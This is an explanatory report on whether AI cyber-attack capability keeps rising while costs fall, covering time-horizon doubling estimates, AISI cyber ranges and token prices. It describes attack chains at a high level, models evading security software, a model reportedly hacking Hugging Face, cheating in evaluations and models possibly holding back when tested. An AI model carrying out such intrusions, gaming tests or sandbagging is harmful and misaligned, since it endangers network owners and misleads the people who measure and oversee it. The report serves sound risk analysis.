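# Will AI-enabled cyber capability keep rising while attacks get cheaper, and what would halt the trend?

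## What exactly is being predicted?

An AI-enabled cyber attack is an intrusion into a computer system in which an AI model does work that a human hacker would otherwise do. The work can range from drafting a deceptive email to breaking into a company's network and copying its files. Criminals, state agencies and companies testing their own defences all use AI models this way.

Many security researchers expect AI models to get better at cyberattacks while each attack gets cheaper. In Britain, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulator (the FCA) told firms in their *joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at lower cost, and that they expect the risks to increase as more advanced models become available. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) write in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the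 Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents threaten to tip the scales completely towards attackers unless new forms of AI-assisted defence arise. The British statement attaches no such condition, and it assumes that more advanced models will keep arriving.

### How an attack gets from a flaw to money

An attacker begins by looking for a way in, such as a flaw in the target's software, a stolen password or an employee who will open a malicious attachment. To use a flaw, the attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that makes the system do something its owner did not allow. Zero-days are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of them or has fixed them, and they are the hardest to find and to defend against.

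*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, lays out the steps that follow a break-in. The attacker secures a stable foothold, collects credentials, gains higher privileges, moves to other machines (called lateral movement) and typically ends in control of the whole network. A criminal must then turn that control into money, usually with ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the criminal can sell the victim the key.

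Data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest that attackers have used AI mostly for preparation. The company examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), 67.3% of the account holders had used AI for preparatory work such as writing malware, and only 6.5% for lateral movement (spreading through a network after breaking in). But over the year, use shifted from breaking into systems towards activity after the break-in, and the share of actors Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could document well, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general. By October 2026, Forlini (2026) was reporting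 in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that models attacked sites autonomously while hackers turned into "AI agent babysitters".

### Models, agents and what they cost to run

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference means running a trained model. Both require computing power, or compute, but the developer pays for training once per model, while someone has to pay for inference every time the model is used.

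A model by itself only takes in text or other data and produces more of it. To make an agent, developers surround the model with software, known as scaffolding, that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little to no human oversight. In an attack, the agent might work much like a human hacker, who scans a machine, reads the result, chooses a likely flaw, tries an exploit, reads the error message and tries something else.

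Each pass through the loop uses tokens, the units of text (usually parts of words) that models read and write and that sellers bill for. Token prices vary widely. Rai (2026) reported in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that in August 2026, just before the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its prices, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5 and $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

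The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has calculated what an attempted attack costs at such prices. It tests agents in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. Completing one of these, a corporate network of about 20 machines, requires 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro.

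Those prices are for attempts, whether or not they succeed. V4-Pro did not get as far through the simulated network as the more expensive models did, and the network had no active defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open-weight release, adds that AISI's figures rest on advertised prices and do not measure a real attacker's costs.

Opus 4.6 was a frontier model when it appeared, one of the most capable in existence. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are open-weight models, meaning their makers have published the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. Anthropic can ban an Opus user, monitor what the model does or withdraw it. The makers of an open-weight model permanently give up these powers when they release it, because other people then have their own copies. Those people can also remove any training to refuse harmful requests. In its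 July comparison, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Expert labour as the limit on attacks

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026), a position paper, makes the clearest economic case for the forecast. It notes that for more than a decade a shortage of skilled people has protected most potential victims. A sophisticated exploit takes expertise and manual work; the attackers who stole data from the credit bureau Equifax needed months. Attackers have therefore either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used the same crude, automated attack on thousands. The paper argues that AI agents remove this limit because they can tailor attacks to thousands of individual victims at once.

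The paper takes much of this reasoning from Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, who express it in a deliberately simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per exploited victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

They note that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million users, but not a thousand times cheaper. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker can infect 1% of a program's users and make $50 from each. Attacking the popular program brings in $5 million, easily enough to cover an exploit that costs $500,000. Attacking the obscure one brings in $5,000. Even if that exploit costs only a tenth as much, $50,000, the attacker would lose $45,000 and so leaves the program alone.

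If an agent looks for the flaw at $100 an attempt and succeeds one time in ten, the cost per success (total spending divided by the number of successes) is $1,000. At that cost, the obscure program becomes worth attacking. This is why Zhuo and colleagues argue that agents don't need to be expert hackers and that frequent failure hardly matters.

An attempt that costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p* is profitable on average only if *p* exceeds *c*/*G*, where *G* is the gain from a success. If an attempt costs $100 and a success gains $5,000, the threshold is 2%, so an agent that succeeded once in a hundred attempts would lose money. A more capable model raises *p*, while cheaper inference lowers *c* and therefore the threshold. At $20 an attempt, a success rate of 0.4% would break even. Either change can make a neglected target profitable to attack.

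The paper's threat model, its description of the attacker, is fairly narrow. The attacker is technically sophisticated and short mainly of human labour. They want to make the largest total profit across many different victims, and do not care who the victims are. They can use the best available agents, through a developer's service or on their own machines. They have none of a state's capabilities, no new way of breaking encryption and no inside access to proprietary infrastructure. Carlini and colleagues left states out because a state attempting a sophisticated attack already has the resources it needs and would have gained little from the models of 2025.

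Zhuo and colleagues conclude that attacks driven by AI agents are "inevitable", mainly because refusals, filters and access controls don't stop anyone who runs an open-weight model or builds offensive tools independently. They reject the objections that attackers may be slow to adopt agents and that investment in frontier AI may stall. They recommend that defenders build their own offensive agents, confine them to audited cyber ranges, stage any release by capability, and use what those agents find to build defensive-only agents that can be shared safely.

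The claim that such attacks are "inevitable" is easier to defend than the claim that their growth is. Booz Allen recounts that Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI in the autumn of 2025, so such attacks were already under way when the paper appeared. The argument about open-weight models does not establish the further prediction that attacks will keep becoming more capable and cheaper, because published weights guarantee only that attackers keep what they already have.

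### Three claims that can fail separately

The forecast is really three claims.

- Capability: AI models will manage longer and harder attacks than they do now, with less human help.
- Cost: a given attack, with the same target and the same result, will become cheaper to carry out.
- Continuation: developers will go on building stronger frontier models.

People tend to make the three claims together because they have mostly been true at the same time. On capability, for example, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. But the cost claim does not depend on the other two, as the case of V4-Pro shows.

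DeepSeek originally charged $3.48 per million output tokens from this model. In May 2026 it made a temporary 75% discount permanent, leaving the price at $0.87, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*. Part of the cut may have been a sales tactic, but the V4 models were also getting cheaper to run. *Nvidia says software cuts DeepSeek V4 token costs fivefold* (Tarre, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that better software alone cut the cost on its Blackwell chips by up to five times within about a month. Nvidia has an interest in this claim because it sells the chips, and "up to" describes the best case. Independent measurements also show costs falling. In the autumn of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* listed a successor, V4.1 Flash, as 56% cheaper to run on one type of Nvidia system than in its own result of 2 October.

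Suppose every developer had stopped training new models when V4 came out. The continuation claim would have been false from that day, and the capability claim would have been false too, or nearly so. But an attacker who had a copy of V4 and spent $500 on inference for an attack might, in the best case, have run the same attack for $100 a month or two later.

The cost claim can also fail while the others hold. In August 2026, while stronger models were still appearing, DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's output price to $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times, Rai reported. DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate resources "more reasonably". Attackers who rent the model from DeepSeek pay the new price, but those who run the published weights elsewhere pay for chips and electricity.

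The cost claim is about the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price, at a given date, of AI work at one unchanging level of performance. The frontier price is the cost of running the best available model on a task. The frontier price can rise for years while the fixed-capability price falls, since buyers may prefer a better model to a cheaper one.

Capability would not stop rising at once if developers stopped producing new models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders have reportedly built better scaffolding and got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-deployment tests had measured.

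### Four ways the trend could break

A deliberate halt is a stop to frontier development that developers choose or governments impose. It would make the continuation claim false by definition and leave the capability claim without new models to support it. It would not by itself make existing models more expensive to run, and might make them cheaper if chips used for training were freed for inference.

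A stall is a stop or sharp slowdown that nobody chose. Money, electricity or chips might run short, or extra spending might buy less and less improvement. A stall could affect capability much as a halt would, but its effect on cost depends on the cause. A shortage of chips or power would raise the price of inference as well as training, whereas diminishing returns would leave developers free to work on making their existing models cheaper.

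Limits on access are meant to keep AI models away from attackers while development continues. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released two models with strong hacking abilities, Mythos Preview and 5.5-Cyber, only to trusted firms. The Straits Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new era* predicted that criminals would catch up however tight the restrictions. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) is less pessimistic. It says such controls may delay attackers but are unlikely to be comprehensive or durable, because open-weight models spread the same abilities. The lag of four to seven months roughly indicates how long that delay might be, although AISI warned that it does not predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump in ability.

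Stronger defence could make real attacks fail more often even if all three claims about models remained true in a laboratory. The cost per success would then rise even as each attempt got cheaper. The National Academies expect attackers to gain first, because finding flaws and writing exploits can be reduced to fewer steps more easily than monitoring and repair can. Over a longer period, they think defenders could gain the advantage by using AI to check and patch their systems continuously, because defenders can see the whole of their own networks and attackers cannot. Price comparisons on an unchanging cyber range would not show this kind of break in the trend, because the simulated flaws stay open from one test to the next, while a real company may have closed its own.

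## How fast is AI cyber capability rising?

Researchers measure the hacking ability of AI models in two ways. One is to give a model many separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, and summarise the results as a time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The other is to test whether the model can attack a whole network in a cyber range. The best models' time horizon has doubled about every five or six months since 2024, and by spring 2026 the tasks had become too easy to measure it. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range, which it had predicted no model released that year would do.

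### How to compute a time horizon

The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that applied it to software engineering. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applies it to hacking, using five existing sets of tasks that take human experts from half a second to 25 hours.

Human time stands in for difficulty. Researchers time experts on each task, or ask experts to estimate the time, and then record how often a model succeeds at it. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and an S-shaped (logistic) curve can describe the decline:

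p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, *H* is the 50% time horizon (the *t* at which *p* is 0.5), and *k* sets how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. Researchers choose the *H* and *k* that best fit the model's results. The 80% horizon is the *t* at which *p* is 0.8, which happens when (t/H)^k is one quarter.

A hypothetical model with *H* = 60 minutes and *k* = 1 would succeed at half of the one-hour tasks, a fifth of the four-hour tasks and four fifths of the 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes. If *k* were 2, its success rate would fall more sharply around the one-hour mark and its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

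To get a trend, researchers take the horizon of the best model at each date and fit an exponential:

H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

where *m* is the number of months since the starting date, H₀ is the horizon on that date and *D* is the doubling time. If the best horizon rose from 15 minutes to two hours over 15 months, it grew eightfold. That is three doublings, so *D* is five months.

A 15-minute horizon refers to tasks that take human experts 15 minutes. The model may need far less time or far more. The horizon also doesn't cover every kind of hacking. AISI interprets one result to mean that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection.

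The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. If the experts' times are all double what they should be, every horizon is doubled too, but the ratio between one model's horizon and the next does not change, so neither does the doubling time. Peters found a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, far below METR's figures for software. In the discussion of that work, Peters agreed that much of the difference could come from the human times behind many of the estimates, which were taken from a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench. Peters's doubling time of about five months was still close to what later and larger studies found. But the error cancels only if it is proportionally the same for short and long tasks, and long tasks tend to have the poorest human data because few experts will sit through them.

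### The measured doubling times

AISI's tasks test skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and web exploitation. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). It allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old models with new ones.

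AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months applied at both the 50% and the 80% level. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months is for the 80% horizon since developers introduced reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). This second estimate is based on only a few models, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time.

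Lyptus Research, a separate group, used 291 tasks to test models dating back to 2019. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. That is a 360-fold increase, or about eight and a half doublings, in seven years. Lyptus calculated that the horizon doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months since 2024.

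| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | five years to mid-2025 | about 5 months | 5.3× |
| AISI, November 2025 | up to November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Lyptus | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| METR, software tasks | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2× |

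AISI and Lyptus both find that progress sped up around 2024, and their estimates of the doubling time since then differ by only a month. This agreement is decent evidence that the speed-up is not a quirk of one set of tasks. It is weaker evidence than two fully independent measurements would be, because both groups use similar methods and test models from many of the same companies. The faster estimates also come from short periods. Two years contain only about five doublings, so one exceptional model at the end can change the estimate.

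British ministers were already citing a faster rate in April 2026. They wrote in a letter to businesses that capability was doubling roughly every four months, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*.

### When the models outgrew the tasks

Two models then exceeded the trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks (eight hours or more) on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

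AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly everything up to that length, the results don't show where its success rate starts to fall, so an *H* of 20 hours fits almost as well as one of 100. AISI could therefore establish that the two models were well above the trend but not how far above. The estimate also depends heavily on the few longest tasks. If AISI had included six more tasks of the same length, some might have been unusually hard for AI models, which would have lowered the estimate.

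Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight and a half hours is roughly five doublings, which at 4.7 months each should have taken almost two years. But Mythos Preview was solving all the tasks of that length less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. This comparison may overstate the acceleration, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat weaker at hacking than the best models of its time. AISI did not say whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

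The limit of 2.5 million tokens lowers the measured horizons. AISI chose it partly because, without a limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. But real attackers can use more tokens. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase is nearly 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate.

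A fixed token limit may also distort the measured speed of progress. AISI observed that newer models benefit disproportionately from additional tokens, so a low limit hides more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. In later work on computing budgets, AISI reported that raising the limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move. The doubling time therefore depends on the budget, and the published ones are probably too long.

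Cheating, by contrast, can inflate scores. If a model reaches the answer by a route that the testers did not intend and they fail to notice, its score overstates its skill at the task. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. If it held back, it would look weaker than it is. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more signs of such awareness than in the previous model. None of these sources measures how much either effect changes the time horizons.

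### From single tasks to whole networks

A hacker who can solve many separate puzzles may still fail to take over a company's network, because an intrusion also requires choosing what to work on next and remembering what the last step revealed. AISI tests these skills with cyber ranges, which its experts build from machines, services and flaws that form an attack chain. The model starts with access to the network.

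The Last Ones, for which AISI priced attempts in July 2026, is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. No publicly released model had finished either until April 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* includes AISI's chart of progress on The Last Ones. Older models such as GPT-4o level off after a few steps however many tokens they use, while the newest models' progress rises steeply after the first million tokens.

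The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones but got stuck on the ordinary office computers in Cooling Tower, rather than on the industrial equipment. A later version of the same model solved The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three out of ten. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models with confidence, but they show that both can complete an attack from beginning to end. The improvement between versions of Mythos Preview also shows that a developer can noticeably raise a model's hacking ability by continuing to train it, without releasing anything under a new name.

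AISI planted a path of flaws in both ranges, but not in its next one, Zero Energy. It spent five months building the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company has separate Windows domains for office work, administration and research. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation, traffic between machines is signed or encrypted, and automated security software runs on the machines.

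Each model started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no network login. AISI gave it the goal of obtaining the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain, and no hints. A hash is the scrambled form in which a system stores a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it in place of the password.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed; an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes.

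A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times out of 12 about one time in twenty, so this record does not prove that GPT-6 Astra never fails. It still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released less than two months earlier.

Such a contrast does not necessarily mean that the underlying skill grew as abruptly as the score. If a model must get all 20 steps of an attack right and succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the attack in about 1% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes 82%. A moderate gain in reliability can therefore turn near-certain failure into likely success on a long task. But AISI also saw behaviour that it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. Steadier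 execution is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

### How far the results carry to real networks

The biggest difference between Zero Energy and a real company is that no human or AI team investigated alerts, cut off machines or changed passwords, though automated security software was running. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, which would give a competent team a good deal of time to notice. We don't know whether the team would notice, because AISI did not test how conspicuous the models were to a human defender.

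A mistake in AISI's set-up also made the range easier. The router's configuration let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI said the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise", in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Real companies misconfigure routers too, and exploiting such a mistake takes skill, but the successes are much stronger evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of their ability to break in. AISI plans to test starts from inside and outside the network separately in the next version of the range.

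Several other conditions favoured the attacker. Some Windows protections did not work well in the simulation, so AISI switched them off, including Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets away from intruders. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models also did not have to copy out large amounts of data unnoticed, encrypt anything or collect a ransom. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. These do not affect how skilled the models are, but they greatly affect who can use that skill, because ordinary customers cannot turn them off.

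The effect of the network's layout is harder to judge. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services for logins and security. It also had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems found in most companies. A larger network would have given the models more to search, but also more careless employees to deceive and more outdated machines to break into.

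The lack of an internet connection and of a human to steer them also held the models back. AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, and expects that better scaffolding or a larger budget would improve the results.

An attacker with an unrestricted copy of either Astra model and a foothold in a modestly sized Windows network could probably take over the network if nobody were responding to alerts. Many organisations have no one doing so overnight. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more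 secure than many real ones. But Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

Some evidence from outside AISI suggests that automated protection alone will not stop the models. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open cyber ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes security software on the target machines. The lab found that frontier systems could alter their malicious code to get past this software, exploit real flaws in websites, and move through internal networks like a company's. However, they completed only a fraction of the tasks, and the test again doesn't show how they would do against a team of human defenders.

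Models have also found flaws in real systems. CyberScoop reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products with AI models and then published 26 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. It normally publishes fewer than five a month. AISI had frontier models look for flaws in a test copy of its own cloud platform for two weeks, and fixed several real problems that they found. In both cases the system's owner could give the models access and check their findings, advantages that an outsider lacks.

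Even so, a model can succeed outside the laboratory. OpenAI slowed its frontier development in August 2026 after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. This single case doesn't show how often a model would succeed, because nobody counts the failed attempts.

Criminals, meanwhile, were using much less than the models could do. In June 2026 an intruder logged into a company's Windows server with stolen credentials and ran a script to list its users and computers. *Attacker Uses Suspected AI-Generated PowerShell Script to Map Active Directory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that investigators at the security company Huntress concluded that an AI model had written the script, partly because its title contained the words "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". The script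 was noisy, and the rest of the attack followed a pattern Huntress had seen for years. Sygnia, another security company, investigated a more ambitious AI-assisted attack. That intruder went from first access to broad control of a large cloud system in about 72 hours, but also used familiar techniques. Neither case resembles the original research that the Astra models did in Zero Energy.

The NCSC expects this pattern to continue. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that in November 2026 NCSC chief executive Richard Horne predicted a possibly unprecedented rise in incidents. He expected this rise because AI could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far greater scale, not because it had invented new kinds of attack. If Horne is right, the time horizon only partly measures the danger, because an agent does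 not have to be an expert hacker to attack thousands of victims, as Zhuo and colleagues argued.

### AISI's forecasting record

AISI has been wrong about the pace of progress several times, each time by underestimating it. After three months, it cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and within another three months Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded that pace too. AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range. After one did, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts throughout the year and that progress still exceeded them.

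AISI's forecasts were all too low, whereas random errors would have made some too high. This suggests that AISI relied too much on the average pace of past progress when progress was speeding up. Plans based on its older doubling times will probably underestimate future progress. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months implies an eightfold increase in the horizon, while one of 4.7 months implies a 34-fold increase.

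But the record does not justify simply assuming a faster trend. The errors of 2026 came from a few large jumps, which may have been a one-off. In that case, the horizon might go on doubling every 4.7 months from its new, higher level, growing about sixfold in the following year. If the jumps instead began a trend with a doubling time of, say, three months, it would grow 16-fold. Results from two or three models are too few to show which is happening.

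AISI's method would also be slow to detect the opposite error. An exponential curve has no ceiling, so if progress levelled off, the fitted line would keep rising until several models had scored far enough below it to lower it. AISI itself describes the curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. On 1 December 2026 it wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow. That was a fair description of its results, but tests that the best models always pass cannot provide such evidence. A model twice as good as GPT-6.2 Astra and one no better would both score 100% on Zero Energy, differing only in speed and token use. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences. Until several generations of models have attempted them, forecasts of continued doubling and of a plateau will both go well beyond the data.

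### Is hacking skill a by-product of general progress?

Developers could stop teaching their models to hack and keep improving their other skills if hacking is a separate skill that they teach on purpose. But if it comes from general skill at coding and reasoning, slowing it would mean slowing progress in the models that companies buy to write software.

Most of the evidence favours the second view. Hacking and programming ability have risen together for years. AISI's December 2025 review found that models had progressed from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to tasks that normally require ten years' experience. Over roughly the same period, their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%. The doubling times since late 2024 are also close, at 4.7 months for AISI's cyber tasks and 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. The gains were also not limited to one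 company's training. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that when GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview in completing a cyber range, AISI took it as a sign that more than one family of models was improving in this way.

Capability also rose from one release to the next. Shortly before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that internal tests had shown significant advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the new model scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took 40 minutes per task instead of 75. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, it solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 55.9%.

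Memorised answers do not seem to explain the cyber gains. OpenAI worried that its models might have seen the flaws in ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, during training, so it assembled 20 serious flaws in Google's V8 browser engine that had only recently become public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the new model did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

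This evidence is correlational, and a developer that trained its models more on both coding and hacking would produce the same pattern. Products such as OpenAI's 5.5-Cyber suggest that developers do put effort into cyber capability. A proper test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with material on hacking and one without, and compare them on both hacking and ordinary programming. The closest work AISI has published is in biology. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous data before training protein models was effective and left their other abilities largely intact, though further training by someone else might undo the effect.

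Hacking would be harder to cut out in this way because so much of it is ordinary technical work. The Astra models beat Zero Energy by drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography, all of which a good programming assistant needs. Finding a bug that lets an intruder in takes much of the same skill as finding one that makes a program crash. If a developer left collections of working exploits and attack exercises out of training, the model would probably be worse at hacking for a while, but it could still read code, form a theory about what is wrong with it and test the theory.

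OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's cyber skill but restricted its use, so only a small group of vetted users can reach the most dangerous functions. Such safeguards can keep the skill from most customers, but AISI's runs with the safeguards disabled show that anyone who can remove them can still use it.

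## Is the price of an AI-run attack falling?

The price of using AI to carry out a given attack is falling fast. On tests of science, mathematics and programming, the price of a fixed level of performance fell roughly five- to tenfold a year between 2024 and 2025. The few comparisons on hacking tasks also show steep falls, though they vary too much to give a reliable rate. But the most capable attack available has often become more expensive, because the newest models attempt harder tasks and use more tokens on them.

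### Four prices that can move in different directions

The claim that AI is getting cheaper can refer to the price per token, the price of a fixed level of capability (the fixed-capability price), the price of the best available model (the frontier price), or the cost per success. The fixed-capability price depends on both the number of tokens the work takes and the price of each token. Only the cost per success includes what an attacker spends on failed attempts.

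Suppose, using invented numbers, that this year's best model costs $10 per million tokens. It uses a million tokens in each attempt to break into a simple network and succeeds half the time. A year later, a cheaper model succeeds just as often, costing $2 per million tokens but using two million per attempt. The new best model still costs $10 per million, but it can also break into a much harder network, where each attempt takes six million tokens and one in three succeeds.

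| Price | This year | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Per million tokens, at this year's best level | $10 | $2 |
| Fixed-capability price of an attempt on the simple network | $10 | $4 |
| Frontier price of an attempt on the hardest feasible network | $10 | $60 |
| Cost per success, simple network | $20 | $8 |
| Cost per success, hard network | no model succeeds | $180 |

An AI-run attack on the simple network now costs 60% less. Always using the best attack available costs six times as much per attempt, but this year no amount of spending on AI would have got an attacker into the harder network.

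### How fast the fixed-capability price falls

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) assembled what they believe is the largest set of prices for running AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They took the lowest advertised token prices between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived copies of the website Artificial Analysis. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software).

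To separate cheaper AI from worse AI, they fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + ε

*Price* is the cost of running one model through the whole benchmark, *t* is the date in years, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The logit of a score *Y* is ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs on a given date, and β₂ measures how the price of the same score changes over time. For example, if β₂ is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

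They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a buyer who cares about cost has no reason to choose it. They also ran the equation on open-weight models alone. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open-weight only | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
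|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| AIME (mock) | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2× | too few models | too few models |

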